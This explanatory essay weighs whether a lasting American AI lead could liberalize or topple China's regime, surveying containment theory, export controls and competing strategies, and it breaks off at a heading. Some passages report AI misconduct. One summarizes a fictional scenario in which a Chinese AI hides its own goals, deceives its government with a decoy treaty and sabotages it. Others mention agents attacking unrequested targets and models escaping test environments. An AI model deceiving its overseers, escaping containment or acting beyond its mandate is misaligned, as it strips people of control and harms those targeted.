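# Lasting AI Superiority as a Means of Changing Rival Regimes

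## What a lasting AI lead is and what it is hoped to do

An AI lead is the time by which one side's best artificial intelligence systems are ahead of another's, usually given in months. In 2026 the United States holds such a lead over China. A lead is lasting if its holders plan no end to it, unlike one they intend to bargain away for a settlement. Some people hope that if democracies keep a lasting lead over autocracies, especially China, the autocracies will liberalize or collapse, as they believe the Soviet Union did after four decades of American pressure.

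The hope that a lasting AI lead will change rival regimes raises technical questions about how far ahead the United States is and whether it can stay there. It also raises the political question of what a ruling party does once it sees that it is behind and has no prospect of catching up.

### How researchers measure the lead

Researchers measure an AI lead in months by giving both sides' models the same tests, putting the results on one scale, and finding when the leading side first reached the trailing side's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses this method to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models on public sale. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American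 company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

The lag was 64 days on November 4, when Kimi's weights came out. Even though Kimi gets no worse, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. The measured lag therefore depends a good deal on the date of the measurement.

The gap also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general capability, found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider for cybersecurity alone. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported in October 2026 that the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months before. Britain's AI Security Institute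 had earlier used its own cyber tests on slightly older Chinese models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions but only four to six months behind on public ones. A plausible reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

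All of these studies compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with America. In Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, further than the best Chinese one, and a shortage of chips in the United States would not explain that. Chinese labs also keep some of their best models closed, and labs on either side may have stronger unreleased models. The true lead could be somewhat shorter or much longer than three months.

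Another difficulty is that the measurements show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, while the hope placed in a lasting lead depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. These two times are equal only if both sides move at the same pace. The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Epoch AI's four-month gap was worth 8 points on its index, similar to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were twice as fast, a four-month lead would cover twice that distance.

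### Compute, export controls and the lead that might be possible

The debate over whether the lead can last is mostly about compute, the computing power that labs use to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialized chips. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the top labs believe in scaling laws, which hold that a model's performance rises at a predictable rate with its size, data and computing power. A lab with more compute can also serve more customers and run more experiments, which lead to better training methods. Labs also increasingly use their existing models to help build the next ones, which requires still more compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, concludes from this that an advantage in compute compounds into a durable lead in AI.

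The US lead in compute is far larger than its lead in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as its American competitor Nvidia. Using satellite pictures, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

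Washington protects this advantage with export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. But a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries.

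China is only months behind despite having about a seventh of the compute. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese labs getting around limits on their access to American technology. They use smuggled and rented chips, and they use thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, a government that stops these practices can expect the gap to widen. Another possibility is that following takes fewer resources than leading, because the follower already knows what can be done and roughly how. In that case, the same measures would widen the gap less. How well such controls work over decades is also disputed.

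Anthropic is more hopeful, and thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tighten export controls and stop distillation. China would then not match the big American releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with the labs it wants to hold back. Some of what it expects may already be happening. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

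Anthropic's stated aims for the lead in its paper are favorable terms with authoritarian states, leverage over Beijing and deterrence. It does not propose the lead as a means of regime change, the replacement of a state's ruling group or political system. It also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects an ongoing contest. An argument that such a lead could bring about a different government in Beijing needs a theory of what prolonged frustration does to a regime, and that theory usually comes from the early Cold War.

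### Kennan's theory of containment

Containment was the American policy of blocking Soviet expansion until the Soviet system changed or broke up. The diplomat George Kennan (1947) gave the reasoning behind it in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, an article he signed "X".

Kennan argued that Soviet leaders were in no hurry because they believed capitalism would eventually fall. He expected them to press wherever they met no resistance, retreat without shame from superior force, and try again somewhere else. They would not be discouraged by a single defeat or persuaded by argument. He therefore recommended steady counterforce wherever they pushed, and then asked what would become of Russia if the West could keep this up for ten to fifteen years.

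He based his answer on weaknesses inside the Soviet Union. War and forced labor had worn the population out. Heavy industry had grown while farming, housing and transport were neglected. Supreme power had changed hands only once, from Lenin to Stalin, and that transfer had taken twelve years to consolidate and killed millions of people. And because the Communist Party tolerated no other organization, nothing else would hold society together if the Party split.

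Containment would add strain from outside. If the West stayed prosperous and united, it would keep contradicting the prophecy that capitalism would decay, and the Kremlin's supporters would lose heart. Soviet leaders would have to act with more moderation abroad. Kennan wrote that these tendencies must eventually end in "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power", because no messianic movement can face frustration forever without adjusting to it.

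Kennan hedged this more than people tend to remember. He called it an exaggeration to say that American behavior alone could soon bring down Soviet power. He warned against threats and bluster, and wanted Washington to frame its demands so that Moscow could comply without losing too much prestige. He also thought the result depended on the United States running its own affairs well. According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, he had mainly economic and political pressure in mind, although the policy became largely military.

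One part of the article is in tension with the remedy. Kennan argued that Soviet rulers, with no capitalists left at home to blame, justified their dictatorship by the menace of capitalists abroad. If so, foreign pressure would strain their rule but also give them an excuse for it. Kennan's implied reply is that the menace was largely invented, so Moscow would have proclaimed it whatever the West did. That reply is weaker when the pressure is real and public, as a ban on chip sales is.

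The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, forty-four years after Kennan's article, and historians still argue over how much containment had to do with it. The idea is attractive because it offered, as American Foreign Relations' *Containment* puts it, an American victory in the long run without preventive war. People who hope for the same from AI keep Kennan's mechanism, but instead of stopping a rival from expanding, they would use a lasting AI lead to keep it behind in a technology on which its economy and army will come to depend. In some versions, the leading democracies also offer a share of the benefits to states that stop competing with them.

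### Four outcomes that people run together

"Breakup" and "mellowing" are very different events, and Kennan's article touches on two more. Much of the talk about "changing" China does not distinguish among the four.

The mildest change hoped for is in a rival's foreign conduct. The same people rule in the same way at home but take fewer risks abroad. Kennan thought the United States could force this kind of "moderation and circumspection" on the Kremlin. Anthropic's stated aims are mostly of this kind.

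Liberalization is a loosening of political control that may stop well short of democracy. For example, censors may let more through, or courts may gain some independence, while the ruling party stays in power. Kennan's "mellowing" is close to this, though he left the word vague enough to cover a softer foreign policy as well.

A change of rulers puts a different person or group in charge but doesn't necessarily make the regime less repressive. Kennan cites Stalin's rise after Lenin as an example of how bloody the process can be, and few would say it made the Soviet Union freer.

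When a state collapses, the institutions that keep order and collect taxes stop working, or the country breaks up. Kennan thought that if the Party were disrupted, Soviet Russia could go "overnight" from one of the strongest national societies to one of the weakest, and he did not describe this as a liberation. The collapse of a nuclear-armed state would alarm its neighbors at least as much as the old government had.

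Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the next. For example, a government that backs down in a trade dispute because its rival has better AI has changed its foreign conduct, but its own citizens may notice no difference.

### The links in the chain

Suppose the outcome that someone wants is a freer China, reached by way of a lasting AI lead. Then at least five things have to go right:

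1. The lead lasts. China does not catch up with its own chips, with rented ones or by copying.
2. Being behind weakens the rival regime, or tempts it to accept what the leading states offer.
3. The weakening produces reform, and not tighter repression or chaos.
4. The rival does not strike first, while it still has the means.
5. The leading states remain democratic through years of holding unmatched power, and keep their offer open.

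A chain like this can be much less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For an even chance overall, each link would need about 87%. One weak link can lower the overall chance as much as five moderate ones. With four links at 90% and a fifth at 20%, the chance that all five hold is about 13%.

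These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has measured the probabilities, and 70% is just a round number. The 17% would also be the chance of success by this route alone, and China could liberalize for reasons unrelated to AI.

The condition "given that the ones before it have held" matters because the links affect one another. A lead large enough to shake the Communist Party's hold on power makes the second link more likely to hold, but it also gives the Party a better reason to strike while it can, which makes the fourth less likely to hold. Someone who guesses at each link separately and multiplies the guesses will miss this.

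Some failures would also be worse than others. If the first link breaks, the United States and China return to something like the close competition of 2026. If the third breaks, people in China may live under a harsher government than they have now. If the fourth breaks, there is a war between nuclear powers.

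## The case that a lasting lead would make autocracies reform or fall

People who hope that a lasting lead would change China describe four ways it might happen. The leading states could offer Beijing a bargain, bring uncensored information to Chinese citizens, wear the regime down as many Americans believe Ronald Reagan wore down the Soviet Union, or use AI to undermine it from within. Most of these writers stop short of calling for regime change, and few have endorsed the overall plan that their combined arguments suggest.

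### The bargain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and calls it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use its AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick). It would also offer a share of what powerful AI produces, such as new medicines and faster growth, to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s on. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off taking the deal too.

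Amodei wrote that if this strategy worked, democracies might turn their superiority into a durable advantage, and the world might enjoy an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the year the Soviet Union broke up. He took the name "entente" from a then-unpublished paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The physicist Max Tegmark has described the strategy as gaining ground among people in national security, AI safety and technology.

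The strength of the bargain depends on how much a government would lose by refusing it. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats his suggestion that AI could sustain economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Suppose the coalition grows at 15 percent a year and an excluded China at 5 percent. If their economies start at the same size, China's will be 40 percent as large as the coalition's after ten years and 16 percent as large after twenty. A government that cares about its power could not ignore that gap for long.

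But this calculation assumes that China gets no growth from AI, and a country that trails by months will get plenty. If China had the same AI as the coalition two years later and grew just as fast with it, its economy would be two years' growth behind, or about a quarter smaller at 15 percent a year. This is a lot to lose, but perhaps not enough to make a ruling party give up its ambitions. So the bargain can work only if China lacks the compute to use its models widely, which is possible given that it has about a seventh of America's, or if the lead is much longer than any measured so far.

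On a strict reading, the bargain also requires little political change. The adversary has to stop competing with democracies, but it does not have to hold elections. Amodei treats the struggle between democracy and autocracy within each country as a separate question, which remains open even if the coalition gets everything it wants abroad.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would go further and promise to leave the rival's politics alone. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner an advantage like the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Since superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead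 of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner proposes that Washington offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and guarantee "noninterference in their affairs", and China would accept safety rules and a ban on the spread of dangerous AI. He expects Beijing to agree because it would have no better option, and he favors making the offer because a desperate rival might otherwise attack. He doubts that a treaty would hold before that point, since either side could break it with a secret crash program and gain a decisive edge within months.

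Aschenbrenner thus wants a lead in order to reach a settlement with the Communist Party that leaves it in power. The lead also has to be long. He contrasts a healthy two-year lead with a two-month lead that would leave no margin for safety, but the gap on public tests in December 2026 was about three months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also doubts the military premise. He asks how a small edge in models turns into domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligent AI would soon run robot factories and so supply the manufacturing too, and his argument depends on that forecast.

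### Information that a censor cannot stop

Amodei's case for political change inside autocracies relies on information. He expects democracies with superior AI to provide channels of communication and AI services that autocracies "lack the technical ability to block or monitor". He thinks countering the autocracies' propaganda and letting people talk would probably be enough, without democracies sending propaganda of their own.

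The theory behind this concerns common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Suppose nine in ten citizens of a dictatorship want the government gone, but each would join a protest only if they expected most of the others to come. As long as censors keep them from learning what the others think, they all stay home. If they discover one another's views, they can revolt without anyone having changed their mind.

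Amodei's example is Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's hold on people. Amodei imagines a superhumanly effective AI version of Popović "in everyone's pocket", which no dictator could block. He also expects better health and education to have a slower effect, since healthier and better-educated people are less inclined to support authoritarian leaders.

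This approach requires a longer lead than a bargain does. The channel and the censorship would both run on AI, so the channel would stay open only while its provider had the better systems. If the censors caught up before the regime changed, they could close it. People in China would also need devices and networks that the state could not easily confiscate or switch off, and better AI models don't obviously provide those.

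Amodei hedges this argument heavily. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to inherently favor democracy, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. He notes that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalize China, which "very much didn't happen", and that the internet may have helped autocrats more than their opponents. He thinks a level playing field would move the world toward democracy gradually, after a long fight that the democracies could lose.

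The political analyst Anders Corr makes a bolder case in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025), which combines the bargain and the information into a sequence. Democracies would first offer China AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens would learn about the benefits of democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr also sees a shorter route, as he thinks Beijing might lift its censorship voluntarily if democracies offered large enough benefits.

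Corr admits that his plan "may sound unlikely". It depends on democracies having a monopoly over the most powerful AI, and on that AI having a million times the knowledge of all of today's science. Even then, Beijing would have a reason to refuse the deal that starts the plan, because it can read in Corr's article that the next step is to break the censorship that protects its rule. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would remove that reason, but a coalition that kept such a promise could not then defeat the censors. Supporters of a bargain have to choose between the two offers, or hope that the benefits are great enough for the Party to risk losing power.

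### Exhaustion

A country can wear down a rival regime without its consent. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Mike Gallagher, a former chair of the House committee on China, argued for this approach in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). They complained that the Biden administration was trying to "manage" a competition it should win.

Their model is Reagan. By their account, the best Cold War strategy was to convince Soviet leaders "that they were on a path to lose", which made those leaders doubt their whole system. In this account, Reagan first rearmed, spoke bluntly, and tried to weaken the Soviet economy. Productive diplomacy came only after he was in the stronger position and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

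Pottinger and Gallagher want Washington to counter China by raising defense spending from about 3 percent of GDP to 4 or even 5. They would end China's normal trade status and extend the controls on advanced chips to quantum computing and biotechnology. They would breach the Great Firewall, the system that censors the Chinese internet. The United States would then hold out for a Chinese leader "who behaves less like an unrelenting foe" than Xi Jinping.

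Critics objected that this much pressure would make Beijing more aggressive. Pottinger and Gallagher argue that Marxist-Leninist dictatorships grow more aggressive as they grow more comfortable, in a reply that ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* quotes at length. They rely on the historian Richard Pipes, who served on Reagan's National Security Council and wrote in 1984 that the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only through failures and worries about its ability to govern. Pipes called for "letting Communism subvert itself", a phrase they use to describe their own view.

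Pottinger and Gallagher were writing about technology in general. AI would strengthen their argument if it gave Beijing repeated proof that it was losing. Every few months, American labs would release something that Chinese labs could not match, and officials who had promised to overtake America would see that goal get further away. Kennan expected something similar when the prophecy of capitalist decay kept failing. But the proof has to be convincing, and if Chinese labs match each American release three months later, the Party can tell itself and its public that China is keeping up.

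Pottinger and Gallagher insist that their strategy "does not mean forcible regime change, subversion, or war". They also say that the only workable outcome is a China "free from communist dictatorship", and cite Taiwan as proof that this is possible. So they want the regime to end through its own failures. ChinaTalk observes that many readers still took this for a call for regime change, understandably. Refusing to sell a rival advanced chips can pass for letting it fail by itself, but breaching its firewall is harder to describe that way. Their tone is also blunter than Kennan's.

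### Subversion from within

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also thinks a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression.

He doesn't say what the intelligence services would do or how far they should go. Degrading a government is different from replacing it, and he does not call for a coup. He does raise a stronger version of his position as a possibility: people may no longer be able to accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution. He proposes that democracies use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.

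The most detailed picture of AI-driven subversion is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which has two endings. In the more hopeful one, the Americans' best AI, Safer-4, is loyal to them, but its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, secretly has its own goals. In July 2028 the two systems negotiate. DeepCent-2 wants resources in space and cares little about what happens on Earth, so it is willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources.

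The two AIs draft a peace treaty as a decoy. They also design a new AI to enforce their real agreement, which will run on new chips in both countries. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. Drones then help carry out a bloodless coup, which is followed by elections.

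Kokotajlo and colleagues label the scenario a forecast, not a recommendation. One idea to take from it is that an AI police force would free dictators from their old worry that soldiers will refuse to fire. But it would also give one system control of all repression, so anyone who could turn that system against the regime could turn the police too. The Party falls in the scenario because it trusted a disloyal AI. A lead in AI would help an outsider exploit such a mistake but would not cause it. A more suspicious Party might keep human officers or restrict what its AI could control.

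The ending is also an odd result for a strategy of spreading democracy. Countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but that the United States obviously controls, and a tiny group of people controls the AIs.

### A slower frontier with the same export controls

Anthropic's official position is narrower than its chief executive's two essays and does not call for regime change, although its paper on 2028 refers readers to both essays. Anthropic also supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects them to go best while the United States is far ahead.

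Amodei's emphasis changed in September 2026, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

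Amodei wanted to keep up the pressure on China. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November, he again asked for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

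Amodei wants to slow China's labs by denying them chips, which would let American labs slow down too without quickly losing their lead. If American labs halved their pace while Chinese labs kept theirs, a three-month lead would disappear in six months, but a 24-month lead would last four years. He thinks that even one or two extra years of safety research would greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

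Spending a lead on safety is a different use from the ones in Amodei's earlier essays. Aschenbrenner also wants to be able to "cash in" part of the lead this way. But American labs can't also use the months they spend on safety to wear down the Communist Party or keep an information channel ahead of its censors. The diplomacy is awkward too, because in January Amodei wanted intelligence services to degrade autocracies from the inside, and by September he wanted the largest of them to join an agreement that would require inspections or something like them.

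### If autocracy could become permanent

Much of the urgency in this case comes from fear of what will happen if democracies do not lead. Aschenbrenner points out that past dictatorships were never permanent, and he thinks superintelligence could change that. AI could examine every citizen for signs of dissent. Robotic soldiers and police would obey one leader perfectly, so he would no longer face coups or popular revolts. Anthropic similarly writes that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that AI may remove this dependence.

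Amodei adds that a balance of power would not solve the problem. If several powers had comparable AI, they might be unable to conquer one another, but each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. He compares the result to the rival blocs in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and thinks such regimes would be "very difficult to overthrow".

If he is right, there is much less reason to be patient. Kennan could recommend waiting because he thought time would work against the Soviet system. Suppose a lasting lead has only a 10 percent chance of freeing China. The strategy would be foolish if China had a 30 percent chance of liberalizing without that pressure, but if the chance without it were close to zero, the strategy would be the best option as long as it did not make war much more likely. People who fear permanent autocracy can therefore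 support the strategy without being optimistic about it.

The difficulty is that the danger depends on what the rival's AI can do, however far behind it is. If American labs develop AI in 2028 that could run an unshakable police state, a China that is 24 months behind will have it in 2030. A lead of fixed length therefore only delays the danger, and it may not delay surveillance at all, since Anthropic reports that the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and to monitor people in Xinjiang.

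A lead that kept growing would give the democracies more time. The most likely source of such a lead is AI that builds better AI, and Amodei now wants a legal limit on how fast that happens. Without a growing lead, either the regime has to give way before it gets automated repression, or the democracies' better AI has to be able to defeat that repression afterward. The AI version of Popović that Amodei imagines in people's pockets would have to do the latter, against automated police that don't tire or change sides.

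## The cases for coexistence and for mutual restraint

Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, two former Obama administration officials, argued in *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019) that engagement with China had failed because it was based on the assumption that outsiders could change the country's political system. At the time, Washington was giving up the hope that trade would liberalize China. Campbell and Sullivan feared that Americans would now expect competition to succeed where engagement had not, "this time forcing capitulation or even collapse". Both men later shaped President Biden's China policy, Sullivan as his national security adviser.

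Advocates of coexistence accept that a lead is useful, but they would use it to get good terms from the Chinese Communist Party without trying to change it. Other critics think that trying to get far ahead is itself a mistake.

### Coexistence from a position of strength

Campbell and Sullivan want a "steady state of clear-eyed coexistence" rather than a final victory. They say American strategy should hold up whatever happens to the Chinese system. This is an advantage over a strategy that depends on the system changing. Deterring an attack on Taiwan is worthwhile whether the Party lasts five more years or fifty. Pressure meant to bring the Party down requires sacrifices before it can produce that result, and it is worth much less if the Party survives.

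Campbell and Sullivan also deny that Kennan's forecast of Soviet decay applies to China. No other American rival in the previous century had reached 60 percent of America's GDP, and China passed that level in 2014. It was the top trading partner of more than two-thirds of the world's countries. The Party had adapted to trouble, often brutally, and its combination of surveillance and AI made it hard for citizens to organize for reform or revolution. If the Chinese state does collapse, they expect the causes to be internal. Amodei also fears AI-aided repression, but he concludes that democracies must get ahead quickly, while Campbell and Sullivan conclude that nobody should plan on the regime's fall.

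Their terms for coexistence are fairly demanding. The United States would accept that it can hardly restore its military primacy in the western Pacific, and would concentrate on deterring China from coercing its neighbors. The two militaries would sign rules for avoiding accidents, like the 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow on ships. Market democracies would set common trade standards, and China would get equal access only if it met them. If Beijing objected that this amounted to economic regime change, it could refuse and trade on worse terms. Washington would restrict only technologies critical to national security and human rights, because broader controls could drive other countries toward China.

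Campbell and Sullivan reject a "grand bargain" in which the United States concedes a sphere of influence in Asia, because they think China would probably break the agreement once it was stronger. The same objection applies to any settlement in which Washington gives up its AI lead, because it could no longer use that lead to enforce the terms. They propose that the United States keep competing with China while coexisting with it, as Sullivan did in office. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a report by journalists who spoke privately with Biden's senior officials and came away with the impression that every move on AI was meant to keep China from getting there first.

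Pottinger and Gallagher attacked this policy in 2024 for merely managing the rivalry. Rush Doshi, who had worked on it in Biden's White House, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that openly seeking an end to Communist rule could set off an escalation before the United States and its allies were ready. RAND's *Stabilizing US China Rivalry* similarly assumes that steadying the rivalry can serve both sides and is essential to avoiding conflict. Its aims are more modest than Campbell and Sullivan's because its researchers did not think a comprehensive agenda for coexistence was plausible yet.

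### Trading the throttle for a slower pace

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib applied this kind of bargaining to AI in October 2026, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026). They were responding to a safety problem, as several unreleased models had broken out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development.

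American labs can slow down only so far by themselves before Chinese labs pass them, so a longer slowdown needs China's agreement. Goldstein and Salib's central claim is that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it "permanently in second place". A deal therefore has to bind both sides and give Beijing a reason to sign instead of continuing to catch up. They suggest using the threat of throttling, which means holding back China's AI, for example by cutting off its access to chips. The United States would give up throttling in exchange for China accepting limits on its pace.

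Mutual limits are harder to design than they sound. Suppose China is three months behind and both countries agree to halve their pace. The capability gap between their models stays the same, but China now needs six months to reach the current American level. An equal slowdown would double the American lead in months and keep China second for as long as the deal lasted. To avoid this, the deal would have to let China move faster for a while, or cap capability at a level where the United States would wait for China to catch up.

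The threat also has to be conditional. If Washington will restrict chips whether or not China slows down, as it would to keep a lasting lead, then China gains nothing by slowing down. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to coordinate with Beijing while keeping export controls in place. Chinese experts interviewed for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times* (Qi, 2026), said that Americans for and against a slowdown were both trying to contain China.

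The United States has not chosen between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the chip controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, Rhodium Group describes this choice and considers a middle path more likely than either. A middle path could leave Washington with controls that are too leaky to frighten Beijing but too entrenched in American politics to trade away.

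There is some direct evidence that Beijing does not want to be the junior partner in an arms control regime. Mark Beall, an American advocate of an AI deal, reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. By his account in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence of what Xi thinks, but it is consistent with Goldstein and Salib's claim.

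*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that both governments should back a single lab, which would be the best in the world, so neither country would come second. By late 2026, Goldstein and Salib were relying on a threat instead.

### Would the winner control what it built?

In 2024 Max Tegmark called the entente strategy a delusion, because researchers are closer to building AI that outperforms people at everything than to knowing how to control it. He thinks nobody would win the race, since the country that built such AI first would lose control of it and everyone else would suffer too. Tegmark distinguishes this from an arms race, in which the winner at least ends up better off than the loser. He wants the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and to keep developing AI tools that people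 can control.

Supporters of a lead can answer that it gives the leader time for safety work. The disagreement then depends on how much danger the race adds. Suppose someone values a future with controlled American superintelligence at 100, one with controlled Chinese superintelligence at 20, and one in which nobody has control at 0. Suppose also that the United States has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first if it races. If both countries slow down, that chance is 50 percent, but whichever country is first has an 80 percent chance of keeping control.

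Slowing down is then worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20), or 48. If the race leaves only a 50 percent chance of control, racing is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20), or 42, so slowing down is better. At 60 percent, racing is worth about 50, so racing is better. The numbers are invented, but they show that two people with the same opinion of the Chinese government can disagree about whether to race.

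The escapes of 2026 somewhat support Tegmark's view, because they happened at the leading companies, where being ahead had not prevented them. But those models were far short of superintelligence, and their escapes don't show whether a few extra years of work would make a stronger system controllable.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI systems may escape human control, yet when discussing China he assumes they will be obedient weapons of the state that built them. Bauschard asks why we should assume that Washington will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

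The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also warns that successful control of AI could leave a tiny group of people, or a single person, in command of the world's only superintelligences for some months. A democracy that won the race in this way might cease to be a democracy.

Even a winner that kept both control and democracy would have to decide what to do next. Gwern asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what use it is to reach human-level AI a year or two before a rival and then stand by while the rival catches up. To prevent the rival from ever catching up, the leader would have to keep obstructing it or attack it.

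### What the lead is in, and who is racing

Bauschard also asks what the lead is supposed to be in. A country can be ahead in cyberattack, cyber defense, robotics, scientific discovery, consumer use or energy supply, and no country has to be ahead in all of them. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China has AI in more of its factories, hospitals and phones. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. He would want to know whether an advantage works outside a test, can overcome the other side's countermeasures, and will survive the next model release.

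Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the two countries are not following the same path to AI leadership. If Chinese citizens see useful AI all around them, a lower score on an American benchmark is unlikely to make them doubt the Party. To help change the regime, the American lead would have to be in something that citizens notice or that the Party needs.

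Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, goes further, writing that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the strong version of the story almost only in the West. In his account, the real race is mostly between American companies, which use the Chinese threat to justify policies that benefit them.

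American companies did promote the story of an AI race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the head of the data company Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive gave similar warnings, has won one worth up to $10 billion. The American government also took up the idea. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites a congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" and the Trump administration's AI plan, whose title includes "Winning the Race".

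A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, though, and Chinese labs that match American releases within about three months are clearly competing, whatever their government calls it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger as a warning about the future. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. American officials would then see China's response as proof that they had been right.

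### A verified deal: Plan A

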